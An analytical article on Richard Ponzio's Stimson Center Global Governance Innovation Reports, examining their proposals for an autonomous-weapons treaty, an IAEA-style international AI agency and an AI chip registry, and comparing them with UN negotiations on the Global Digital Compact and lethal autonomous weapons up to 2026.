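# Richard Ponzio's Global Governance Innovation Reports and their AI governance recommendations

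## Who writes the reports, and what the 2023 edition said about AI

The Global Governance Innovation Reports (GGIR) are yearly studies of how to reform the United Nations and the institutions around it. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published the first in June 2023 and has published one every year since. Richard Ponzio, who directs the center's Global Governance, Justice and Security Program, leads the work. The reports treat AI as one of several problems that no government can manage alone, and no edition takes it as its main theme. Ponzio and his co-authors propose remedies ranging from a treaty on autonomous weapons to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wrote the first two editions while diplomats in New York were preparing UN texts on the same subjects, so readers can compare their proposals with what governments agreed to.

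### The program and its two series

The Global Governance Innovation Reports (GGIRs) grew out of the Commission on Global Security, Justice and Governance, chaired in 2015 by Madeleine Albright, a former US Secretary of State, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former foreign minister of Nigeria. The commission's report warned of violence in fragile states, runaway climate change, and cross-border economic shocks and cyberattacks. Four commission members wrote the foreword to the first GGIR and presented the series as a continuation of the commission's work. That first edition, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2023* (Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues, 2023), added "unconstrained artificial intelligence" to the list of dangers.

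In the years between, the program followed the UN's calendar closely. The Global Governance Innovation Network lists a report for each June: *UN 2.0* in 2020, *Beyond UN75* in 2021, and *Road to 2023* in 2022. Stimson prepares and promotes the reports through this network, which it founded with the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), an association of scholars; the Brazilian think tank Plataforma CIPÓ; and Leiden University in the Netherlands. By October 2025, the network had seven lead institutions, including the Global Institute for Strategic Research in Qatar, and ninety-five partners, according to ACUNS's *The Global Governance Innovation Network*.

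Ponzio's most frequent co-author is Nudhara Yusuf, who was the network's facilitator when the series began and co-wrote the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Joris Larik, a senior advisor to the program, co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 editions. William Durch, who edited the 2023 edition, became a co-author in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Network* page.

Each edition has a theme. GGIR 2023 covers peace, security and humanitarian action, GGIR 2024 covers the governance of the world economy, and GGIR 2025 covers the environment and carrying out what world leaders agreed in 2024. A fourth edition followed in 2026. The same program writes the Future of International Cooperation Report (FIC), which comes out in September and which readers easily confuse with the GGIR. Stimson publishes the FIC with the Doha Forum, Qatar's yearly diplomatic conference, and since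 2023 with the Qatari institute as well. The FIC covers technology in more depth. Its 2024 edition has technology governance in its title, and Ponzio and his co-authors first proposed their AI agency in the FIC, not in a GGIR.

In GGIR 2023, Ponzio and colleagues thank the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, and the governments of Qatar and Switzerland for their support. Qatar is involved in both series, since it helped fund the first GGIR and hosts the forum that co-publishes the FIC. The 2023 AI proposals serve no obvious Qatari interest.

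### The UN process the reports were meant to influence

In September 2020, the UN's member states marked its seventy-fifth anniversary with the UN75 declaration, which asked Secretary-General António Guterres to recommend how to respond to the problems ahead. A year later he published *Our Common Agenda*, a report that proposed, among other things, a Summit of the Future. Governments planned the summit for 2023 but postponed it to September 2024. It produced the Pact for the Future, which covers subjects from disarmament to finance, and two shorter accompanying documents, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations.

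GGIR 2023 came out fifteen months before the summit, while governments were still arguing over procedure. Ponzio and colleagues urged them to begin on the substance "without further delay". They also hoped to make Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper on war and disarmament due in July 2023, more ambitious. This is why the series' first proposals on AI concerned weapons. They hardly cover the general-purpose systems that have since come to dominate the debate.

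### What GGIR 2023 proposed

The report makes about two dozen main recommendations and has no chapter on AI. It introduces an index that ranks the G7 and BRICS countries by their support for multilateral institutions, with Germany first and Russia last, and a survey of citizens in the same twelve countries. The main discussion of AI takes up part of three pages at the end of the disarmament chapter, after nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional arms.

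One proposal in those pages, which has little to do with AI directly, is a treaty on cyberattacks against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear infrastructure, which would include nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Ponzio and colleagues observe that no existing treaty covers such attacks. Theirs would prohibit deliberate attacks on the networks connected to these sites and class them as intentional attacks on civilians, and therefore as war crimes. They also propose weaker measures that governments could adopt sooner: a politically binding program of action on cybersecurity, like the one for small arms, and an international body for joint research on terrorist threats to these networks. Because private companies own much of the infrastructure, states would also have to involve the operators in defending it.

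There is a good case for naming the offence, since hacking a cooling system can kill people just as bombing one can. But prosecuting a war crime requires identifying who committed it, and the origin of a cyberattack is often hard to prove. In that passage, Ponzio and colleagues do not name a body that would investigate an attack or decide who was behind it.

Their second proposal is an international advisory board on lethal autonomous weapons. It would bring together experts in humanitarian law and rules of engagement, military ethicists, engineers and religious leaders to study what such weapons mean for the conduct of war. Governments already had a forum of their own experts in Geneva. The board would add people who do not speak for a state, to consider whether a machine should decide to kill at all, even when the killing is lawful. Some diplomats have raised the same concern. The United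 Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that when the General Assembly committee debated these weapons in November 2023, members heard that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical.

The third and most prominent proposal is a legally binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons. It is the only one of these proposals that appears in a heading in the executive summary. Ponzio and colleagues call the treaty urgent because, they argue, AI makes warfare deadlier and more efficient. They also cite the risks of civilian casualties and racial profiling. They recommend starting with a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and gives every member state a vote. The idea already had powerful supporters, including Guterres, who had called for international limits on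 such weapons in his list of priorities for 2023.

They are less clear about what the treaty would forbid. They compare it to the prohibitions on landmines and biological weapons, but in the next sentence they suggest limiting autonomous weapons to the targets that remotely piloted ones may attack, which would leave the weapons legal. A limit on targets also wouldn't settle whether a person or a machine decides to strike.

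### What "meaningful human control" requires

GGIR 2023 describes the treaty's purpose as maintaining "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, and the report doesn't define it where it uses it. Human Rights Watch (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data rather than human inputs. A person still switches the weapon on, and the question is how much that person must know and be able to do for the attack to count as controlled by a human.

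Campaigners give two parts of an answer to what meaningful control requires. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international alliance of campaign groups, counts the user's working understanding of the system as a key component. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), says the weapon's effects must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. On this view, an officer using a drone that circles over an area and attacks radar stations has meaningful control if they know which signals trigger it and have good reason to think that only military radars in that area emit them. The officer lacks meaningful control if nobody can explain the drone's targeting criteria, even if they press the button themselves.

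Russia, the United States and others object that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. International humanitarian law already requires every army to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. The usual reply is that this law binds states and individuals, not machines (Reuters interview with the chair of the Geneva expert talks, carried by ThePrint, March 2026). If a weapon picks a target that its commander neither intended nor could foresee, it may be impossible to hold anyone personally to account.

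The experts' draft shows that both sides have a point. Much of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* restates existing law, under which armies may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians and may use them only with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Other parts go further and would bar states from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, letting them keep only the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and a November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That requirement would close the accountability gap, because a commander who must be able to predict a weapon's effects can answer for them. It is also the easiest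 part to weaken. Human Rights Watch complained in January 2026 that the drafters had deleted the words about predictable and explainable effects, and without them defence ministries can decide for themselves what "context-appropriate" means.

### Where the treaty stands in late 2026

Within months, the UN General Assembly took the first step that GGIR 2023 had recommended by adopting its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2023, and the full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, while the United States voted in favour, as Arab News reported in *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) affirmed that international law applies to these weapons but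 did not open treaty negotiations.

A second resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3. China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among the fifteen states that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The resolution set up talks in New York in 2025, open to every member state. In October 2026, 163 states supported the Assembly's latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

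But the drafting stayed in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit naturally. Its parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text.

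A review conference in November had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and in a video message he asked delegates for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

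*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed on the last night, though it is a partisan one, since Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The majority had started from a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, it changed the protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

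The talks will therefore continue until 2028 with no commitment to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that one could see the glass as half empty. The sceptics have the stronger case, because the mandate leaves open whether the outcome will be binding, and any party can block it again in 2028. It therefore commits Russia and the United States to nothing they had previously refused.

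Ponzio and colleagues look right in hindsight about the choice of forum. They wanted to start in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. When discussing likely spoilers, they worried about the veto in the Security Council, but it was a veto in Geneva that stopped the treaty. Løvold also concludes that states serious about rules on AI weapons will have to pursue them elsewhere.

A majority in the UN General Assembly could mandate treaty negotiations over Russian objections, but votes there overstate support for a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but still opposes new binding rules. The disarmament chapter of GGIR 2023 includes a cautionary example, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was negotiated under the Assembly's authority and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A weapons treaty made the same way might establish a norm and put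 pressure on governments outside it, but at first it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

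## The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency, 2023 to 2024

GGIR 2023 treated AI mainly as a weapons problem. Three months later, in September 2023, Ponzio and three co-authors addressed AI as a whole in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, or IA2, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They argued that existing rules left AI safety largely to the companies building the systems, and that those companies were racing one another.

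The International Atomic Energy Agency was already a popular model for AI governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called in spring 2023 for a similar body to govern work on superintelligence, and Guterres soon backed the idea. OpenAI's version would cover only companies and governments whose AI passed a set level of capability, but it could inspect them, audit them and restrict what they released. Ponzio and his co-authors understood Guterres to want a UN office for AI, and they thought a small office might lack the capacity and authority to coordinate others. They proposed an agency with a much broader remit than OpenAI's version but much less power.

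### The five functions

The 2023 plan proposed five functions for the agency. Nine months later, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Larik, 2024) extended them to trade.

| September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Raise the profile of global AI regulation, argue for it and find money for it | Improve oversight of AI regulation, including trade in AI and the use of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on AI-enabled goods |
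| Advise the UN General Assembly and Security Council on AI and cyber technology | Also advise the WTO, the G20 and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body |
| Monitor and report on companies' safeguards | Also monitor AI compute, partly through a registry of AI chips |
| Help states and regional bodies coordinate their use of AI for development | Also coordinate with the WTO, the G20 and UNCTAD |
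| Coordinate international initiatives on AI governance and spread good practice | No real change |

Only the third function resembles the IAEA's main work, which is inspecting civilian nuclear sites to verify that nobody diverts material to weapons. The new agency would check companies against an international regulatory framework that did not yet exist. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted states to build that framework on the principles of safety, sustainability and inclusion. By sustainability they meant mostly that the rules should keep pace with the technology and survive rivalry between the great powers. Companies would report their safety measures and the risks of their products, and auditors would check them. The Stimson Center plan also calls for banning or suspending AI that breaches human rights law until adequate safeguards are in place, but it does not give the agency or anyone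 else the power to order a suspension.

The AI chapter also does not say which states could join, whether companies would have a vote, who would pay, whether a treaty or a UN resolution would create the agency, or what would happen if a government refused an audit. These omissions matter because the IAEA's inspections depend on a bargain. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Ponzio and his co-authors offered help with AI for development but did not make it conditional on accepting monitoring. The countries with the leading AI companies don't need that help, so the plan gives them little reason to accept the agency's audits.

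One argument for starting with a weak body is that an agency can exist before states agree on its strongest powers. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work.

By June 2024 the agency's first function had changed from promoting regulation, as proposed in 2023, to overseeing it. Ponzio and his colleagues present "oversight" as part of the earlier plan, but the word does not appear in the original list of functions. Overseeing regulation implies some authority over the governments that regulate, and Ponzio and his colleagues do not explain where that authority would come from.

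### The advisory panel

Ponzio and his co-authors accepted that the agency, like governments, would know less about AI than the companies it watched. They therefore proposed an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel, which would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate policy. Its members would include people from industry and leading researchers, some of whom had warned about AI's dangers. The panel would write comprehensive reports and answer policymakers' technical questions quickly. A UN advisory body on AI that Guterres was about to convene could work out the details.

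The IPCC is a good model for the reports, but it works too slowly to give quick answers. Its main assessments appear every six to seven years, after several rounds of review and approval by governments. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment point out that an AI report prepared this way would be out of date when published. They suggest splitting the work among smaller panels, as governments did for the ozone layer, and adding a service that warns of new dangers as they appear.

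Whether the panel should include company scientists is harder to settle. They know the newest systems best, and a panel without them might never see those systems. But they would be advising the agency that monitors their employers, and the 2023 plan has no rule on conflicts of interest.

### Weapons with a lawyer on board

The same 2023 report also proposed that each autonomous weapon's software include a "digital advocate", a component that would hold the weapon to the laws of war even after it lost contact with its operators. GGIR 2023's treaty proposal does not include this idea. While the weapon was still in contact, the advocate would warn operators if an order seemed likely to break the law. Governments that refuse to reveal a weapon's source code might agree to share the advocate's code, which could build some trust between rivals. At a minimum, the treaty would ban nuclear weapons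 that can select and attack targets with no human involved.

This is hard to reconcile with the "meaningful human control" that Ponzio and his colleagues had called for in June, because a digital advocate is most useful when nobody controls the weapon any longer. It would also have to judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, which is difficult even for trained officers. A rival who has read the advocate's code still can't tell whether the weapon in the field is running it.

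The report's remaining technology proposal was milder. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted the Global Digital Compact to bring together the technology targets scattered across the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and add missing ones, such as targets for beneficial uses of AI.

### Why a trade report needed a chip registry

The agency's new tasks matched GGIR 2024's economic theme. Governments had mostly dealt with digital trade through bilateral and regional agreements, whose rules on moving data across borders differed. The agency would help make these rules compatible and help the WTO apply its own. It would also advise on using AI to give early warning of shortages and shipping delays.

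The WTO role is the least convincing addition. In the same chapter, Ponzio and colleagues say the organization's appeals body has been frozen since 2019. Governments can still appeal rulings, but the body can't hear the appeals. Ponzio and colleagues do not say whether the AI agency could interpret trade rules itself or only offer advice, which would not be enough to unblock the appeals.

Ponzio and colleagues note that countries have no standard way to measure how much AI compute they have. A few firms dominate the supply of high-end chips, so regulators could monitor the hardware more easily than the software that runs on it. The agency would therefore keep an international registry of new, cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers. The registry would show which organizations were building large computing facilities and help governments enforce bans on irresponsible uses.

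The reports are vague about the agency's funding and results. They acknowledge that groups of states keep objecting to the cost of new bodies, and they suggest pooling resources. An annex lists indicators of the agency's success, such as more monitoring of green computing and more agreements on data exchange. The evidence for both would come from the agency's own reports, and neither measures whether the agency finds missing chips.

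### Following one shipment

Ponzio and colleagues do not specify what the registry would record or who would report to it, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes 10,000 advanced chips. The manufacturer enters each chip's serial number in the registry, along with the name of the first buyer, a company in Malaysia that builds servers. That company confirms delivery and records which servers contain which chips. It then sells the servers to a cloud provider in Brazil, and customs officials check the shipment against the entries. The provider confirms arrival and gives the address of its data centre, where an inspector could later compare a sample of serial numbers with the record. Reselling or scrapping a chip requires a new entry.

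A regulator now knows who owns the chips and where they are, and can estimate the most computation they could perform. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^25 over ninety days. The regulator also learns of discrepancies that someone has to explain, such as 10,000 chips leaving Malaysia and only 9,000 arriving in Brazil.

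The registry would leave much untracked. If the provider rented all 10,000 chips to a foreign developer over the internet, the registry would show no change because no chip had moved. It also would not show whether the developer was training a new model or running an old one. After training, the developer could copy the model to another country as a file. Chips sold before the registry opened would also be missing, since the proposal covers only new ones.

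Participation is another weak point. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan account for more than 90 percent of the design and production of specialized AI chips. Having so few producers would make reporting manageable, but each absence would leave a large gap in the registry's data. Taiwan has no seat at the UN and would need a special arrangement. China would have reason to stay out, because a registry that exposes smuggling would help the United States enforce its export controls on Chinese buyers.

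### What chips reveal about capability

Ponzio and colleagues call chips a useful indicator of AI capabilities, partly because chips are easier to count than skilled people. In places they use "AI compute" and "AI capabilities" almost interchangeably. But a model's capabilities also depend on its training data and algorithms, and a developer with better algorithms can get the same performance from fewer chips.

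The 10,000 chips in the example could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. A regulator could calculate this from the registry, but could not tell how capable the resulting model would be, because the registry would contain no information about the owner's algorithms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models while staying below a fixed threshold.

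Chips still matter because researchers need them to test the ideas that make later models more efficient. A registry could therefore help a regulator judge which companies and countries can advance the technology, but it would not help much in judging how dangerous any one model is.

In GGIR 2024, Ponzio and colleagues justify green-computing standards by citing a projection that data centres could use up to 21 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, but a later projection is much lower. The 21 percent figure comes from MIT's *New tools are available to help reduce the energy that AI models devour* (2023), a news article that attributes it to unnamed forecasts. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to MIT News. Knowable Magazine, also drawing on the agency, equates 414 terawatt-hours with about 1.5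 percent of global use. On that basis, 21 percent of current consumption would be about 5,800 terawatt-hours, while 945 terawatt-hours is about 3.4 percent, and that share will be smaller if total use grows by 2030.

### The September 2024 version

Ponzio and his co-authors kept the proposed agency in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, published the same month as the Summit of the Future. They placed it in the half of the report on development, with a diagram on "operationalizing" it for development, and covered autonomous weapons separately under peace and security. This emphasis on development suits the agency's softer functions better than its monitoring role.

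The reports seem to have dropped their own proposed scientific panel in favor of the UN's. GGIR 2024 had already said that the panel in the draft Global Digital Compact could support the agency instead. By September, the Stimson Center report's list of abbreviations included the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and no longer included the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel. The change was sensible because governments were about to create one panel and did not need a second.

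### Can an atomic agency govern software?

Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material and a large industrial programme that even governments struggle to hide. Each new bomb needs more of that material, whereas a copy of a trained AI model costs almost nothing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment make a similar comparison and add that fear of mutual destruction pushed Washington and Moscow towards arms control, while the United States and China are still racing each other in AI. They therefore see little prospect of a treaty and a universal agency, at least in the short term.

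Ponzio and his co-authors had conceded much of the technical point in 2023, writing that the IAEA can install cameras and sensors and usually knows when someone has blocked them, whereas AI has no clear physical marker. They responded by proposing to give the AI agency strong expertise and a scientific panel. That doesn't answer the objection, because experts can't assess a model if nobody has disclosed that it exists.

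The chip registry is a better answer because chips are physical objects that the agency could count. The Carnegie researchers agree that chips would be easier to control than models or algorithms. But counting chips helps mainly before and during training. Once a finished model has spread, the agency could not recall the copies. At most, it could use the registry to identify facilities large enough to run many of them at once.

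### One agency or several?

The Carnegie Endowment researchers expect, and prefer, a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, the IPCC, development banks and smaller clubs of states. They argue that AI also needs different groups of countries for different tasks. Nearly every country could join a scientific assessment, while only a few like-minded states might accept demanding safety standards. Separate bodies can also start work without waiting for a treaty.

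Their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty, but banks reduce their business with countries on its blacklist, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A group of chip-producing states could begin a registry in the same way, long before all UN members agreed on one.

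The main argument for a central agency is fairness. In its plan, the Stimson Center warns against letting a small group make the rules and then spending decades trying to reduce its control, as has happened with the Security Council. The Carnegie researchers recognize this danger in their own approach. They also admit that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, duplicate work and let governments choose whichever forum suits them, especially when nobody coordinates them.

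Most of the functions on Ponzio's list would help fill that coordinating role, so the two designs are less opposed than they look. They conflict over monitoring, where the Carnegie argument is stronger. Only a few states are crucial for tracking chips, and they are unlikely to entrust it first to a body open to everyone.

### Would it duplicate existing bodies?

The draft Global Digital Compact called for a scientific panel and a UN office to coordinate work on new technologies. Ponzio and colleagues warned that these might duplicate the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNCTAD and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. They did not consider whether their own proposed agency, which has a broader remit than the panel or the office, might do the same.

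A new agency that shares good practice and coordinates initiatives would overlap with several existing bodies, which weakens the case for it. The OECD already publishes AI principles and tracks AI incidents, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reports on AI work across the UN system. The Carnegie Endowment researchers also describe how the World Health Organization and the IAEA have begun work on AI in their own fields. Supporters can reply that these bodies need a coordinator, though the bodies would have to accept the new agency's lead. The chip registry is easier to defend against this objection because none of the bodies that Ponzio and colleagues name keeps one.

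## How the proposals compare with what the UN negotiated up to September 2024

The Global Digital Compact that world leaders adopted in September 2024 provides for a scientific panel on AI, which Ponzio and his co-authors had recommended a year earlier, but not for an international AI agency or a chip registry. The drafts and dates suggest that the panel probably wasn't a result of their influence, although they had promoted their ideas to diplomats throughout the negotiations.

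### One submission, many publications

The UN invited anyone to submit written proposals for the Compact. By April 2024 it had received more than 400 contributions on behalf of over 6,000 organisations, and more than 5,000 people had joined its meetings and "deep dives", according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024). The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists one submission from the Stimson Center, dated October 2022, which points to eleven pages of a longer document. Stimson first proposed its AI agency eleven months later. Most other contributors wrote in March and April 2023, including the United States, China, the European Union, Google and Microsoft.

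This written consultation closed before the agency proposal existed, so Stimson never submitted the proposal to it. Ponzio and his co-authors published the proposal in September 2023 and presented it at conferences. They wrote that year's FIC for the Doha Forum of 10 and 11 December, whose participants include ministers and diplomats.

A month before Doha, they presented the report in France. The Paris Peace Forum's *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Al-Baker, 2023) lists an hour-long roundtable on 11 November, which Ponzio moderated with Fatema Al-Baker of the Doha Forum. The speakers were Yusuf, lead author of the AI chapter; María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly; Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative, which works on data governance; and Chris Sharrock, Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs. None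 of them was there as a government's negotiator.

Ponzio made the case again on 4 April 2024 in the Diplomatic Courier, with Mubarak Al-Kuwari, who directs the Doha Forum, and Sultan Barakat, who directs the Qatari institute that co-publishes the FIC. They urged governments to adopt the Compact and then go further by creating the agency. They wrote that the agency's design should reflect any relevant recommendations from the UN AI Advisory Body, the expert group Guterres appointed in 2023. The article came too late to affect the Compact's first draft, which is dated 1 April. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who were leading the talks, presented the draft to governments on 5 April, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives Ways to Achieve Them*.

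GGIR 2024 followed in June with the most direct request, that the Compact and the Pact's chapter on technology "should consider an agile international agency". Ponzio and colleagues had read Revision 1 of the Compact, issued in May, and noted that it already contained a scientific panel and a coordinating office. They were asking governments to add a third and much larger institution with three months of negotiation left.

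### The Nairobi conference

The program's best chance to reach the negotiators in person was the civil society conference that the UN held in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May 2024 in support of the summit. Yusuf was one of its co-chairs. Ponzio and colleagues count 53 participating governments and reproduce UN figures that add up to about 2,160 participants from civil society, nearly three quarters of them African. On the first day, these participants reported their recommendations to the diplomats leading the negotiations on all three summit documents, including the Compact.

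On the second day the conference launched twenty "ImPact Coalitions", which were meant to pair civil society groups and other experts with governments willing to champion a reform. Their subjects ranged from international finance to drug policy and revision of the UN Charter. One covered AI and cyber technology, and another covered digital divides. The coalitions were meant to supply negotiators with expertise and arguments until the September summit, and then to help carry out what governments had agreed.

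This was a sensible plan, because a small country's UN mission has few specialists and may welcome a prepared argument. Ponzio and colleagues suggested that the AI coalition find supporters in industry, work towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, and "begin to lay the groundwork" for an agency like the one they proposed and a panel like the one on climate change. They did not name a government that had agreed to champion the agency.

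Revision 1 appeared five days after the Nairobi conference closed, so the conference had little time to affect it. The draft did not include an AI agency. It did include the scientific panel, but that had been in the text since 1 April, before the conference. The coalitions might still have influenced later drafts, but those did not include an agency either.

### What changed between the drafts

The table compares Stimson's proposals with three versions of the Compact.

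| | Stimson proposal | First draft, 1 April 2024 | Revision 1, 15 May 2024 | Adopted text, 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | International Artificial Intelligence Agency, September 2023 | None | None | None |
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel, September 2023 | International Scientific Panel on AI, with "six-monthly reports" | Panel on "AI and Emerging Technologies", with no fixed timetable | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
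| Intergovernmental dialogue | No separate forum; the agency would coordinate governments, September 2023 | Annual dialogue among experts from government, industry and civil society | "International Contact Group" of government experts | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| UN technology office | None; the agency was preferred to "a small office", September 2023 | "Dedicated office" for digital and emerging technology | Office to coordinate the UN's work, built on the technology envoy's office | Guterres to propose such an office |
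| Chip registry | Registry run by the agency, June 2024 | None | None | None |

The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) tasked the panel with reporting twice a year, giving early warning of dangers, and helping countries agree on definitions and methods for assessing AI. The draft also asked Guterres to set up a fund for AI in development, with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025.

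ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, complained that the draft lacked intergovernmental forums and relied on non-governmental bodies such as the panel. A more favourable comment, published by the South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries, called the panel "timely" as a global early warning system and judged a binding agreement on new rights in data and AI unlikely to come soon.

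Revision 1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) broadened the panel's subject and dropped its six-month deadline. It also replaced the open dialogue with a contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance, which gave governments the forum that ICT4Peace had found missing. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) notes that the chapter's stated aim changed between April and May, from having governments "govern emerging technologies" to having them only "enhance international governance" of those technologies.

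Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, brought back the dialogue but described it as a meeting of member states. The panel would now report once a year and have "balanced geographic representation". The new office had to be "lean", and the fund lost its 100 million dollar target. Revision 2 also limited a central passage on safe and trustworthy AI to "the non-military domain", which put Stimson's proposals on autonomous weapons outside the Compact's scope. But it added a commitment to "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

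On 11 July the drafters put the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) under a silence procedure, in which a text is accepted unless a government objects before a deadline. Leaders adopted the final version on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future. By then the dialogue was again open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

Ponzio and his colleagues had said they wanted to encourage more ambition in the negotiations, but the drafts became less ambitious on AI during the months when the group was campaigning hardest. For example, the negotiators chose the kind of small technology office that Ponzio and his co-authors had considered inadequate in 2023.

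The missing chip registry is weaker evidence of governments' views. Stimson proposed it in June 2024, after the first two drafts had come out, so its absence from them can't count as a rejection. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues had already suggested an international registry of AI chips in February 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Ponzio and colleagues described the registry as already "proposed" and said their agency could run it.

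### Did Stimson influence the scientific panel?

If Stimson influenced the panel, its proposal should predate the UN draft, and the wording might be similar. A negotiator or an official document might credit Stimson. The case for influence would also be stronger if few others had proposed the same thing.

The Stimson Center report could have influenced the Compact, since it appeared in September 2023, seven months before the Compact's first draft. But Canada and France had already announced plans in December 2018 for an international panel on AI, modeled on the climate panel. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that began work in 2020. In August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman called in *Foreign Affairs* for a scientific body on AI like the climate panel. Ponzio and his co-authors cite that article in their report.

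More proposals followed within weeks. In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global panel of experts to report on the science of AI, again citing the climate panel. The next day, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published their own version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their co-authors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By early 2024, diplomats had several models to choose from, some with far better-known sponsors than Stimson.

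The wording doesn't suggest that the drafters borrowed from Stimson either. Stimson proposed an "intergovernmental" panel that would cover cyber technology as well as AI, and neither feature is in the first draft. Both panels would write reports, but so would almost any scientific panel. The AI Advisory Body's December 2023 interim report is a closer match. The first of the seven functions it listed for international AI governance was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". In Revision 1, governments promise to "assess the future directions and implications of AI and emerging technologies". The drafters very probably took that line from the Advisory Body.

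The Advisory Body also had better access, because the UN technology envoy's office supported both its work and the consultations on the Compact. The Stimson Center report might have had some influence through the Advisory Body, since it had suggested that the body work out how to set up the panel. But the body's members could have found the idea in many other places, and many knew the field well enough not to need it from a think tank.

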